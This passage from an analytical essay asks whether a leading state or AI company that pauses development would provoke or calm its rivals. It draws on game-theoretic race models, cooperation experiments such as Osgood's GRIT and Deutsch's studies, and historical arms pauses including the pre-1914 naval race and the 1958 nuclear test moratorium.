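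The effect of a one-sided pause depends on C, the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe. At C = 1, the rival keeps racing. The pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 15%, but the pausing state's payoff falls from 0.125 to −0.15 while the rival's rises from 0.125 to 0.70. At C = 3, a rival that sees the pause does better by joining it, with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.40. A rival that can't see what the other state is doing does better by pausing only if it thinks the other state is more than 43% likely to pause. When C is above 3.75, the rival does better by pausing whatever the other state does.

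A pause does not provoke the rival in any of these ranges. It would do so only if a joint race were so dangerous that a state would back out of it. If the risk were 40% when both raced, and C lay between 1.2 and 2.33, each state would pause against a racing rival and race against a paused one. This is the game of Chicken, and here restraint does tempt the rival to race.

### How much danger a second racer adds

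The 3.75 threshold exists only because the second racer adds ten percentage points of risk. If one racer were as dangerous as two, a state facing a racing rival couldn't make itself safer by pausing, so it should race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one racer is as dangerous as two in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research institute RAND.

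In one model, two countries each either develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, gets a larger prize than the second. If either accelerates, both suffer the same fixed loss. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country accelerating alone comes first three times in four. Accelerating while its rival holds back raises a country's expected prize by 2 but triggers the loss, so joint restraint is stable if the loss exceeds 2. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss whatever it does, and accelerating too still raises its expected prize by 2.

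Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Their algebra supports only the narrower claims that joint restraint can be stable if acceleration is harmful enough, and that holding back alone against an accelerating rival is never the better choice. They don't estimate the prizes or the harm, so the claim that the United States and China are currently in the prisoner's dilemma is a judgment. They also list as a limitation that the model assumes the same harm whether one country accelerates or both do, since two might be more dangerous. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime.

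Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they assume that racing brings little even to the winner. In their "trust dilemma", each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one state races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

That result comes almost entirely from the difference between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman defend by arguing that a race could bring a great-power war, loss of control over the AI, or a coup by the few people who control it. The numbers only illustrate their argument. A government that doubted these dangers could value winning alone at more than 10 and would then again face a prisoner's dilemma.

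A government that takes the dangers seriously may still build superintelligence because it fears that its rival will. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Their remedy is a believable promise to hold back if the other side does.

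### When one state is ahead

The states in these examples start level, so the examples can't show whether a leader has more room to pause than a laggard. Models that can show this go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams give up safety for speed. More teams and greater enmity between them make a disaster more likely, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can do the same. The result depends on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. The paper also assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which leaves a state with little reason to pause. Its quantities are abstract and not based on measurements of real teams.

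*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which both sides learn about the technology as they compete. In each period, a state can deploy the technology immediately or wait to understand it better. A laggard with almost no hope of winning waits. A laggard that is closer behind and hates to lose deploys technology it only partly understands, because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it often becomes more careful, since it can then get the same performance at less risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which a state is behind but still has a chance to win.

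A leader's pause could therefore increase the danger before reducing it. If the laggard starts out hopelessly behind, the pause brings it within reach of winning, and it begins to take risks that it would not have taken before. That would be provocation in the strict sense. The danger might then fall as the two drew level. Stafford and colleagues don't model a leader that stops learning, so this is an extrapolation from their result.

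They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, a laggard stays out if deploying its most powerful version carries an 18% risk of disaster, but deploys if research cuts the risk to 16%. A leader that spent its pause on safety research and published the results might therefore lead a rival to deploy. Once both sides are deploying, further safety improvements lower the overall risk.

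Waiting is advantageous in this model partly because the model assumes the technology eventually becomes perfectly safe, though Stafford and colleagues got similar results when they dropped that assumption. They chose the risks and the level of enmity to illustrate the argument, and when several outcomes are possible, they focus on the safest.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take the leader's pause as their subject. They use four variables. The first is the capability gap between the two states. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The third is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and the fourth is uncertainty about what building it would take. Depending on these, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

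| World | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | pauses | pauses |
| Trust | pauses if it expects the laggard to | pauses if it expects the leader to |
| Subversion | pauses | races |
| Preemption | races | races |

Subversion is the world that opponents of a one-sided pause fear. Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both went at the same pace. With little uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give:

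| | Leader finishes first | Risk of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 88% | 15% | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Only the laggard races | 62% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Only the leader races | 97% | 15% | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both pause | 88% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. The leader's pause more than halves the risk of catastrophe but raises the laggard's chance of finishing first from 12% to 38%. The laggard exploits the pause, but the pause doesn't provoke it, since it would have raced anyway. With this gap between them, the two states stay in Subversion as long as the catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is worse, the laggard pauses too.

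In this model, a leader that pauses still finishes first 62% of the time against a racing laggard, which explains why it is willing to pause. Such a pause is closer to careful development than to a complete stop, and a leader that did stop could not count on those odds. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15%, and the same figure determines how much speed a state gains by racing. They base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys did not cover how much a pause would lower that chance or how much time it would lose, so the 15% is a judgment.

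The paper concludes that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. It cites open letters, polls and government summits as signs that people now expect more harm from uncontrolled AI than they used to. But the model's result depends on the size of that harm relative to the prize for winning, and a government that becomes more impressed by AI may raise its estimate of both.

### Pausing from behind

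Some people argue that the laggard should pause first. If it is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a careful leader. Once the laggard visibly stops, the leader has no close rival and can slow down too without losing its lead. This argument holds only if the laggard prefers the leader's victory to a catastrophe and expects little benefit from having the second-best AI. The leader must also be able to see the pause and to restart in time if the laggard does.

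Roussel and colleagues have both states choose at the same time, but their formulas can also test this argument if the laggard chooses first. The argument holds when the gap is the same and a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good. If the states choose at the same time, both race and the laggard's payoff is −0.05. If the laggard pauses first and the leader can see it, the leader gets 0.88 by pausing too and 0.68 by racing, so it pauses, and the laggard gets 0.12.

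Pausing is worse for the laggard in the earlier case, where the catastrophe is twice as bad. The leader then pauses even if the laggard races, so the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and only 0.12 by pausing. Pausing makes sense for the laggard only if the leader would otherwise race. If the leader has a reputation for caution, the laggard has less reason to hold back.

A leader can also reward the laggard for restraint, though the restraint is then part of a bargain rather than unilateral. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares some of its discoveries as long as the laggard stays out of the race. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. Money would work less well, because a laggard could take a single payment and then go back to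 racing, while a leader paying in instalments would stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to return to the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

If winning matters a great deal, the deal works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. The result depends on each side being able to respond over time to what the other does. Stafford and Trager show that the sides don't need perfect monitoring, but they leave open how to measure a fair amount of AI research to share.

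### A rival that can see the pause and answer it

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, as both sides do in real races. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety knowledge allows.

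If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If the risk is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader would gain from slowing down briefly even if its rival never slowed down. Between these levels, both joint racing and joint pacing are stable. In the paper's example, the upper limit of this middle range is twice the lower limit. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

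The middle range matters most for a one-sided slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh follow a leader with a small lead that slows to the safe pace while its rival races to catch up. In one case, the rival then slows down too, and both stay safe permanently. In the other, it keeps racing, so the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The rival behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so the leader can't yet tell whether the rival is exploiting its slowdown.

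The outcome depends on what the leader expects the rival to do after catching up, which the model does not specify. The profit and risk figures are illustrative. Secrecy also makes pacing harder in the model. If firms keep new AI systems private for a while before release, one that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before the other notices. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short.

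Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that stopping is permanent and get a stronger result. Once the danger of going further outweighs the profit, a firm that visibly stops can count on its rival to stop too, because the rival no longer needs to keep up. If news of a stop reaches the rival too late for it to respond, the two firms may never stop. If the news arrives sooner but still with some delay, both eventually stop, though each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be one that never stops, both race until disaster strikes.

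Better monitoring doesn't always help. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make an early joint stop unstable, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. The early stop becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. These results assume that stopping is irreversible. An AI company can resume training, so its rival learns much less from seeing it stop.

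### How long a leader can stop

Unlike these models, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the length of a pause in months. Its follower starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. The further behind the follower is, the more there is to learn, so diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month.

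A follower that learns partly from the leader's work needs longer than six months to close a six-month gap after the leader stops, because it has less left to learn as the gap shrinks. If the gap is 100 units, the follower has to advance by about 16.7 units a month to keep its distance behind a moving leader, with perhaps 13.3 coming from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After the leader stops, the follower's speed falls to about 10 units a month when the gap is 50 units, and to below 5 when it is 10. Catching up takes about 12 months, compared with six for a follower that advances at 16.7 units a month entirely through its own research.

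However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that the two are consistent if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader through diffusion. Neither that share nor the lag is a measurement of China.

If both countries race, Gan's model gives an 80% chance of a global catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety work, the chance falls to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. The leader restarts just as the follower catches up, and still finishes first because it kept adding chips during the pause. If the leader uses the freed computing to serve customers instead of for safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 71%.

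In Gan's calculations, the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does. The figures therefore show how much ground a leader can safely lose, but they can't show whether its pause would calm or provoke anyone.

The fall to 29% also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example by intervening against the other. A follower that expected such an intervention would have the motive for preventive war that Patell and Guest describe. If both programmes run to completion, the one-sided pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. These figures also rest on another judgment by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% for a leader developing at full speed.

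Some domestic limits make the world less safe in this model. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which makes the leader slow down whenever its work becomes too dangerous. The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use an older AI model has a similar effect, raising the global chance to 87%.

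Both limits slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month carries the most risk. This gives the less careful follower time to reach the same dangerous level. A limit that spreads the delay over the whole period works much better. If the leader devotes 25% of its computing to safety and 5% to capability research throughout, instead of the usual 50%, the global chance of catastrophe is 41%. But a leader that devotes less than about 0.85% to capability research loses its lead before it finishes.

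### Why a joint pause runs out of time

A joint pause avoids giving the follower the lead, but each country could still cheat in secret. Gan asks how long two governments would keep paying for enough monitoring to prevent this. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that gets caught in time gets 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

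"In time" means before the cheating country has caught up, and that period shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 if it started after two, even though the visible gap between the two countries would stay the same.

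Inspectors with less time must look harder, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, before paying for inspections. Enough monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start and would cost 1.80 after two years. The cost reaches the gain at month 18.9, after which neither country would willingly pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8 of the planned 36. If it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start. The limit would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its own programme after catching the other cheating.

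The limit comes earlier between similar countries. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. If both sides promised to do the same safety research and the same inspectors checked that they did, the limit in the original example would extend to month 25.5.

Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also a chosen number. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result than the date, since it requires only that computing power keeps growing during the pause. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop that growth.

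Gan also assumes that cheating succeeds if the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

A race is also much less dangerous under the example's payoffs than in Gan's simulated scenario. That scenario uses an 80% chance of catastrophe, which is illustrative, not an estimate. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The fear of catastrophe that makes a government willing to pause also makes it reluctant to punish a rival that cheats. The threat would work only after about six months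 of safety research had made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring would have become too expensive.

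## Experiments on how people respond to one-sided cooperation

To model how a rival would respond to a pause, researchers must first assume what the rival wants. Psychologists have studied such responses more directly by pairing people with an opponent who cooperates and observing what they do.

### Osgood's procedure

Several of these experiments set out to test Charles Osgood's 1962 scheme of graduated concessions, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), which he thought of as an arms race run backwards. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives it ten rules. A government first declares that it wants to reduce tension and that a series of steps will follow. It announces a small step that others can verify, invites the other side to do something in return, and takes the step on the promised date whatever the answer. The next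 step is larger if the other side responds. Otherwise, the government continues with steps of about the same size, hoping that the pressure to respond will build.

Throughout, the government keeps the ability to respond to a nuclear or conventional attack. It also varies the fields and regions in which it makes concessions, so that it never becomes badly exposed in any one of them.

Other rules are meant to prevent misunderstanding. A government shouldn't begin with a large, sudden concession, because the other side may take it for a loss of nerve and become more aggressive, as in Jervis's deterrence model. It shouldn't specify exactly what it wants in return, because a precise request sounds like a demand backed by a threat. Osgood thought an opponent would soften more by choosing to respond than because of anything the first party did. He also ruled out mixing concessions with threats,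 since each makes the other less believable. Amodei broke this rule in his essay when he called for a shared slowdown while asking Washington to cut off China's supply of chips.

An AI company that followed GRIT might announce a one-month delay to a single model, let outside evaluators confirm it and invite competitors to do something similar. It would keep its chips and staff so that it could resume development. If a competitor reciprocated, the next delay might last three months.

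GRIT falls between unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A party using GRIT doesn't stop when the other side ignores it, but it doesn't offer more either. Bidgood notes that Osgood's later version puts much more emphasis on guarding against a rival that takes advantage. Osgood considered Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests the only real trial of his idea, though Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT at the time, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987).

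### An opponent who always cooperates

*The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965) reports the most discouraging result for one-sided restraint. Each subject and an opponent needed a communication channel that only one of them could use at a time, and each could force the other off it with what the subject believed were electric shocks. The opponent was actually a program that behaved like a pacifist. It claimed its fair turn, never gave a shock and didn't yield until it received one. Most subjects dominated it anyway, and learning about its principles did little to change their minds.

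*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) describes how the psychologist Morton Deutsch's group at Columbia University compared unconditional cooperation with tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gained 10 points if both cooperated and lost 10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player lost 20 and the other gained 20. Every subject played four series of 30 rounds. In one series the opponent always cooperated, in another it copied the subject's last move, and in a third it never cooperated. In the fourth, the opponent was another subject.

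A subject whose opponent always cooperates scores 600 points over 30 rounds by never cooperating, but only 300 by always cooperating. If the opponent instead plays tit-for-tat and begins by cooperating, a subject who always cooperates still scores 300, while one who never cooperates gains 20 points in the first round and loses 10 in each of the other 29, ending with −270.

Subjects mostly behaved as this arithmetic suggests. In five of the six versions of the game, they cooperated more with an opponent who played tit-for-tat than with one who always cooperated. In four versions, they cooperated less with the opponent who always cooperated than pairs of real subjects did with each other. This looks like provocation in the strict sense, but the cause may be the lack of retaliation rather than the generosity, because real partners also hit back when exploited.

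The exception was a version that displayed the same payoffs differently. It described the uncooperative choice as giving subjects 20 points and taking 30 from the other player, and the cooperative choice as giving subjects 10 and taking nothing from the other player. In this version, people cooperated more with the opponent who always cooperated than with the one who copied them. Unconditional cooperation worked worst in two other displays, where cooperating looked like giving the other player a gift. Perhaps people are more reluctant to take from a stranger than to withhold a gift.

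Deutsch's group also recorded what subjects in a related prisoner's dilemma expected the other player to do next, which bears on whether people treat such a game as a prisoner's dilemma or as a stag hunt. Subjects who expected the other player to cooperate did so themselves 51% of the time and took advantage the rest of the time. Those who expected no cooperation cooperated 22% of the time.

The players' history also mattered. When both had cooperated in the last round and the subject expected the other to continue, the subject cooperated 77% of the time. The rate was 45% when the subject had just exploited a cooperative partner and expected that partner to cooperate again. These results don't prove that expectations cause cooperation, since cooperative people may expect others to resemble them. They suggest that assurance about a rival would be enough to get some players to cooperate but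 would have no effect on others, even when all face the same payoffs.

### Defence without retaliation

An opponent can refuse to be exploited without attacking anyone. Deutsch's group tested this in a richer game, whose players could reward each other, cooperate, look after themselves, defend themselves or attack. One player was always an accomplice of the researchers, who followed one of these strategies:

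| Strategy | When the subject attacks or threatens | When the subject cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the other cheek | rewards the subject | cooperates |
| Non-punitive | protects itself but doesn't hit back | cooperates |
| Deterrent | threatens, and counterattacks if attacked | cooperates |

Deutsch and three colleagues reported in 1967 that the non-punitive strategy drew the most cooperation. The accomplice using it neither rewarded attacks nor retaliated, so subjects had nothing to gain by attacking and no grievance. Subjects exploited the accomplice who turned the other cheek and responded to the deterrent strategy with more aggression.

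In another variant, which the researchers called the "Reformed Sinner", the accomplice was hostile for 15 rounds, disarmed in the sixteenth, and then either turned the other cheek or followed the non-punitive strategy. This resembles a powerful state that suddenly turns conciliatory, and one might expect people to treat such a state with more respect than one that had always been meek.

*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) lists several faults in this first experiment. Men and women were unevenly spread across the strategies. The researchers had to discard many subjects who were so cooperative that they never saw how the accomplice responded to an attack. The results also matched the researchers' expectations so closely that they worried they had influenced the subjects, so they automated the experiment and repeated it with almost no contact with subjects.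 The results were similar, except that turning the other cheek after a hostile start worked less well than before. This suggests that a reputation for toughness may not protect someone who then gives up all defence.

The discarded subjects matter when applying the result to AI, because the experiment only shows how to handle people who start out uncooperative. A rival that would have cooperated anyway might not exploit even a defenceless partner. But a government or company that already trusted its rival that much would have little need for advice about restraint.

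Good security is probably the closest equivalent in AI to non-punitive defence. If a laboratory pauses and prevents rivals from stealing its models or copying their outputs, it reduces what those rivals gain from the pause without taking any action against them. Export controls are harder to classify, because an American official may see them as self-protection while the Chinese government treats them as an attack.

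Other experiments also count against punishing people. In a 2008 study by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and colleagues, players in a modified prisoner's dilemma could pay to punish each other. This was not an effective strategy, according to *Punishment Not a Succesful Play*, a news report by Jiang. Withdrawing cooperation is different from punishing in this way, and tit-for-tat, which does withdraw cooperation, works well. A doctoral thesis by Santa Barbara (1972) studied pairs of real subjects instead of programmed opponents, and found that the highly cooperative pairs combined cooperative signals with firmness.

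### When the answer is unreliable or late

An opponent can reward cooperation only if they notice it. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents play three 100-round games against a computer that copied their last move only some of the time. How much the adolescents cooperated depended on how reliably the computer copied them.

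Deutsch's payoffs show how reliable a copier has to be. Cooperating costs a player 10 points in the current round, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's cooperation in the next round is worth 30. If the opponent copies a move with probability *p* and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating now raises the chance of its cooperation next time from 1 − *p* to *p*. Cooperating therefore pays when

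30 × (2*p* − 1) > 10,

or when *p* is above two-thirds.

Suppose a rival wants to copy a laboratory's every move, but its spies are right only 70% of the time about whether the laboratory has paused. Pausing then lowers the laboratory's payoff by 10 and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 12, so pausing is only slightly better than racing. At 65% accuracy the expected gain would be only 9, and a self-interested laboratory would race even though its rival was willing to answer restraint with restraint. Poor monitoring can thus make a rival that is willing to reciprocate look the same as an indifferent one.

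Delay has a similar effect. In another computer game, people cooperated more when the computer rewarded or punished their choices quickly. The researchers suggested that a faster response may increase cooperation as much as a larger one. If rivals take a year to notice that a laboratory has stopped training, the laboratory may have resumed before they respond.

### Tests of GRIT itself

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested GRIT in a laboratory arms race in 1968. Players held missiles, which they could convert into factories. Two players who both disarmed did well, but a player who kept more missiles than the other gained at the other's expense. Subjects faced a programmed opponent that either matched their last level of disarmament or went slightly further, and some received honest announcements of what it would do. Both strategies led to more disarmament than occurred when two subjects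 played each other. Going further than the subject added little to matching, though it worked better with honest announcements. Much of GRIT's success in this game may therefore come from reciprocating rather than from going first.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory work in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's steps. Announcing a cooperative aim increased cooperation, repeated concessions built trust, and roughly equal power protected the conciliatory party from exploitation. In AI, people most often ask the leading states and companies to hold back. Their lead gives them that protection, but a long pause would gradually remove it.

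In one experiment, a programmed opponent answered the subject's first penalty with some level of retaliation, then began sending honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects cooperated more if the retaliation had equalled their own penalty than if it had cost them five or 20 points. This difference soon faded, presumably because the opponent did not punish subjects who exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

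Osgood's rules only partly solve this problem. Under them, a government may defend itself but should also continue its small concessions when it gets nothing back. Bidgood cites a further objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, that each successful exchange raises the stakes and therefore the temptation to cheat. A company planning to exploit a year's pause might still match a one-month delay, which would barely set it back. Osgood would reply that the risk comes in small amounts. That is true of the early steps, but AI development may not allow many of them before one that matters a great deal.

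### How people judge another country's promises

Laboratory players see points on a screen, while citizens and officials have to interpret what a foreign government is doing. A Kennedy-era study of college-educated Americans, now in the Nautilus Institute archive, found that one of the strongest influences on their views was assurance, meaning the expectation that the Soviet Union would not attack. The study could not establish whether a change in power had made them more trusting or only less afraid.

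Survey experiments avoid some of this difficulty by giving people randomly chosen versions of a story. Patell and Guest cite one such study, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro in 2021, as finding that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurance more believable. They suggest that a rival may expect a state that has held back before to do so again, or may think the state values its reputation too much to lose it. On either account, the first act of restraint earns less trust than later ones, and an AI race may leave little time to build a record.

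Takei's 2025 survey experiment provides evidence that the shame of breaking a promise can also make the promise believable. It studied audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a promise. The effect depends on people abroad expecting voters to care.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on the American public, using the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who changed their minds most in response to a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinion further apart. This result challenges theories of costly signalling, which generally treat the sacrifice behind a concession as a fact that everyone can see.

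In the earlier example of a costly concession, a rival's confidence rose from 40% to 67% because it believed that trustworthy states would concede three times as often as exploiters. Someone who thinks exploiters would concede just as often stays at 40%, and someone who suspects a trick may end up lower. If advisers in Beijing or Washington differ in this way, a pause will strengthen the case of those who already favoured cooperation but do little to persuade the hawks, so its effect would depend on which advisers the leader listens to. A survey of the public can't show which advisers those will be, and its participants don't bear the consequences of guessing wrong.

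None of these experiments was about AI. To study AI restraint, researchers could tell some participants that a foreign laboratory had paused and others that it had continued as planned, then ask how fast their own country should develop AI. They would need to vary whether inspectors had confirmed the pause, and to include officials and company managers as well as the public. The experiment would still measure what people recommend rather than what their institutions do.

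### From the laboratory to governments and companies

Critics often object that the stakes in these games are trivial. Deutsch's group tested this by having some subjects play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma for real dollars and others for imaginary ones. Those playing for real money cooperated in 6.3 rounds on average, compared with 9.2 for the others. The amount of real money made little difference. Subjects cooperated in 7.7 rounds when the basic payoffs were 1 and 2 cents, 6.25 when they were 5 and 10 cents, and 6.3 when they were 1 and 2 dollars, but these differences were not statistically significant.

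Money had the opposite effect in a bargaining experiment at eight sites in Europe and the United States, where players could agree on how to divide a sum or each take a separate amount. Deutsch reports that people cooperated more for money than for points. Higher stakes seem to make people pursue whatever the game rewards, which was exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma and agreement in the bargaining game. The American sites also differed from each other as much as the countries did, which is a reason not to attribute such differences to national character or rely too heavily on results from a single laboratory.

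The games leave out a disaster that both players would suffer. In the small model of an AI race, exploiting a paused rival stopped being the better choice once a catastrophe was bad enough. The laboratory prisoner's dilemmas resemble only the cases below that point, because exploiting a cooperator always earns more in the current round. Their results are a fair warning about a rival that wants to win and isn't very worried about AI, but they are much less informative about one that is frightened of what it is building.

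Most subjects also decided alone, whereas governments and companies decide in groups. In Deutsch's prisoner's dilemma, groups of three cooperated somewhat less than individuals and were somewhat more likely to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate. Three strangers in a laboratory are very different from a ministry or a board of directors, but the result is discouraging for unilateral restraint.

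Organisations also contain people who profit from the race. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, a critique from the 1960s, Horowitz objected that supporters of one-sided steps expected too much of psychology. Workers in arms factories depended on the Cold War for their jobs, and both governments used the rivalry to motivate their citizens. A concession could therefore make many people at home more afraid, even if it calmed the enemy. AI companies have investors and suppliers in a comparable position, so an executive may believe that a competitor's pause is sincere and still be unable to pause in return.

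Real rivals also have more choices than experimental subjects. They can steal a paused developer's models, hire its staff, or announce a matching pause while training in secret. But they can also talk before they choose, admit inspectors or sign a contract, which would have helped many of the subjects. Restraint that led to such talks could be worthwhile even if simply continuing to cooperate would invite exploitation, as it did in most of these games.

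## Arms pauses and cuts, and what rivals did next

Governments have slowed, paused or cut their own weapons programmes often enough for historians to study what their rivals did next. But rivals also have their own reasons to build or stop, so their actions can look like a response when they aren't.

### British battleships before the First World War

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship worth two or three ordinary ones. The previous government had planned to order four large ships of this kind a year. The new Liberal government wanted the money for social programmes, so it ordered three in 1906, three in 1907 and two in 1908. It made only one order conditional, holding back the third ship of 1907 until that year's peace conference at The Hague, where it hoped other powers would limit their navies too. Germany refused to discuss the subject. Parliament debated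 the naval budget in public, so Berlin knew what London was ordering.

In March 1908 the German parliament voted to build four new battleships a year for the next four years, up from three. Germany ordered four large ships that year, while Britain ordered two. The British public was alarmed, and in 1909 the British government ordered eight.

Germany's naval expansion began before the British cuts, so its later increase is weaker evidence that restraint provokes rivals than it first appears. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, and laws of 1898 and 1900 started the programme. In 1905 he decided to match the new British battleships, and the German parliament voted the money in May 1906, before Britain's Liberals had cut anything. Only the increase from three ships to four came after the cuts.

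The British cuts did make it more rewarding for Germany to build four ships a year. Three German ships a year against four British ones would have slightly exceeded Tirpitz's ratio, but four against two would have closed the gap quickly. Tirpitz also assumed that Britain would not be alarmed, and told the Kaiser that the bill looked "as small and harmless as possible". He probably exploited the British slowdown, but it is much less certain that he would have asked for fewer ships without it, since he had wanted a bigger fleet for a decade.

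Offers of joint restraint also failed. Winston Churchill, who took charge of the British navy in 1911, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain and Germany would stop building battleships for a year. Maurer (2014) writes that the German government still considered the idea nonsense in the spring of 1914. Maurer (1997) explains in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* that the two countries' aims were hard to reconcile because Britain wanted to remove the threat from the German fleet and Germany wanted a powerful one.

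Germany could not afford both Europe's largest army and its second-largest navy, so from 1912 it stopped trying to keep up with Britain at sea. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, against 26 for Germany. Germany therefore had 58% as many as Britain, short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz wanted.

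### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume if they didn't. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, notes that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained that Moscow had put its promise "in bold headlines" and its condition in small type.

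Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and had officials add tests, because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards and wanted the data first. By the strict definition this was provocation, since the prospect of a pause led the United States to test more than it had planned. The Soviets did the same. They resumed in September and carried out 17 tests in two months. Eisenhower overlooked two more that they held in the first days of November, after the agreed start of the pause.

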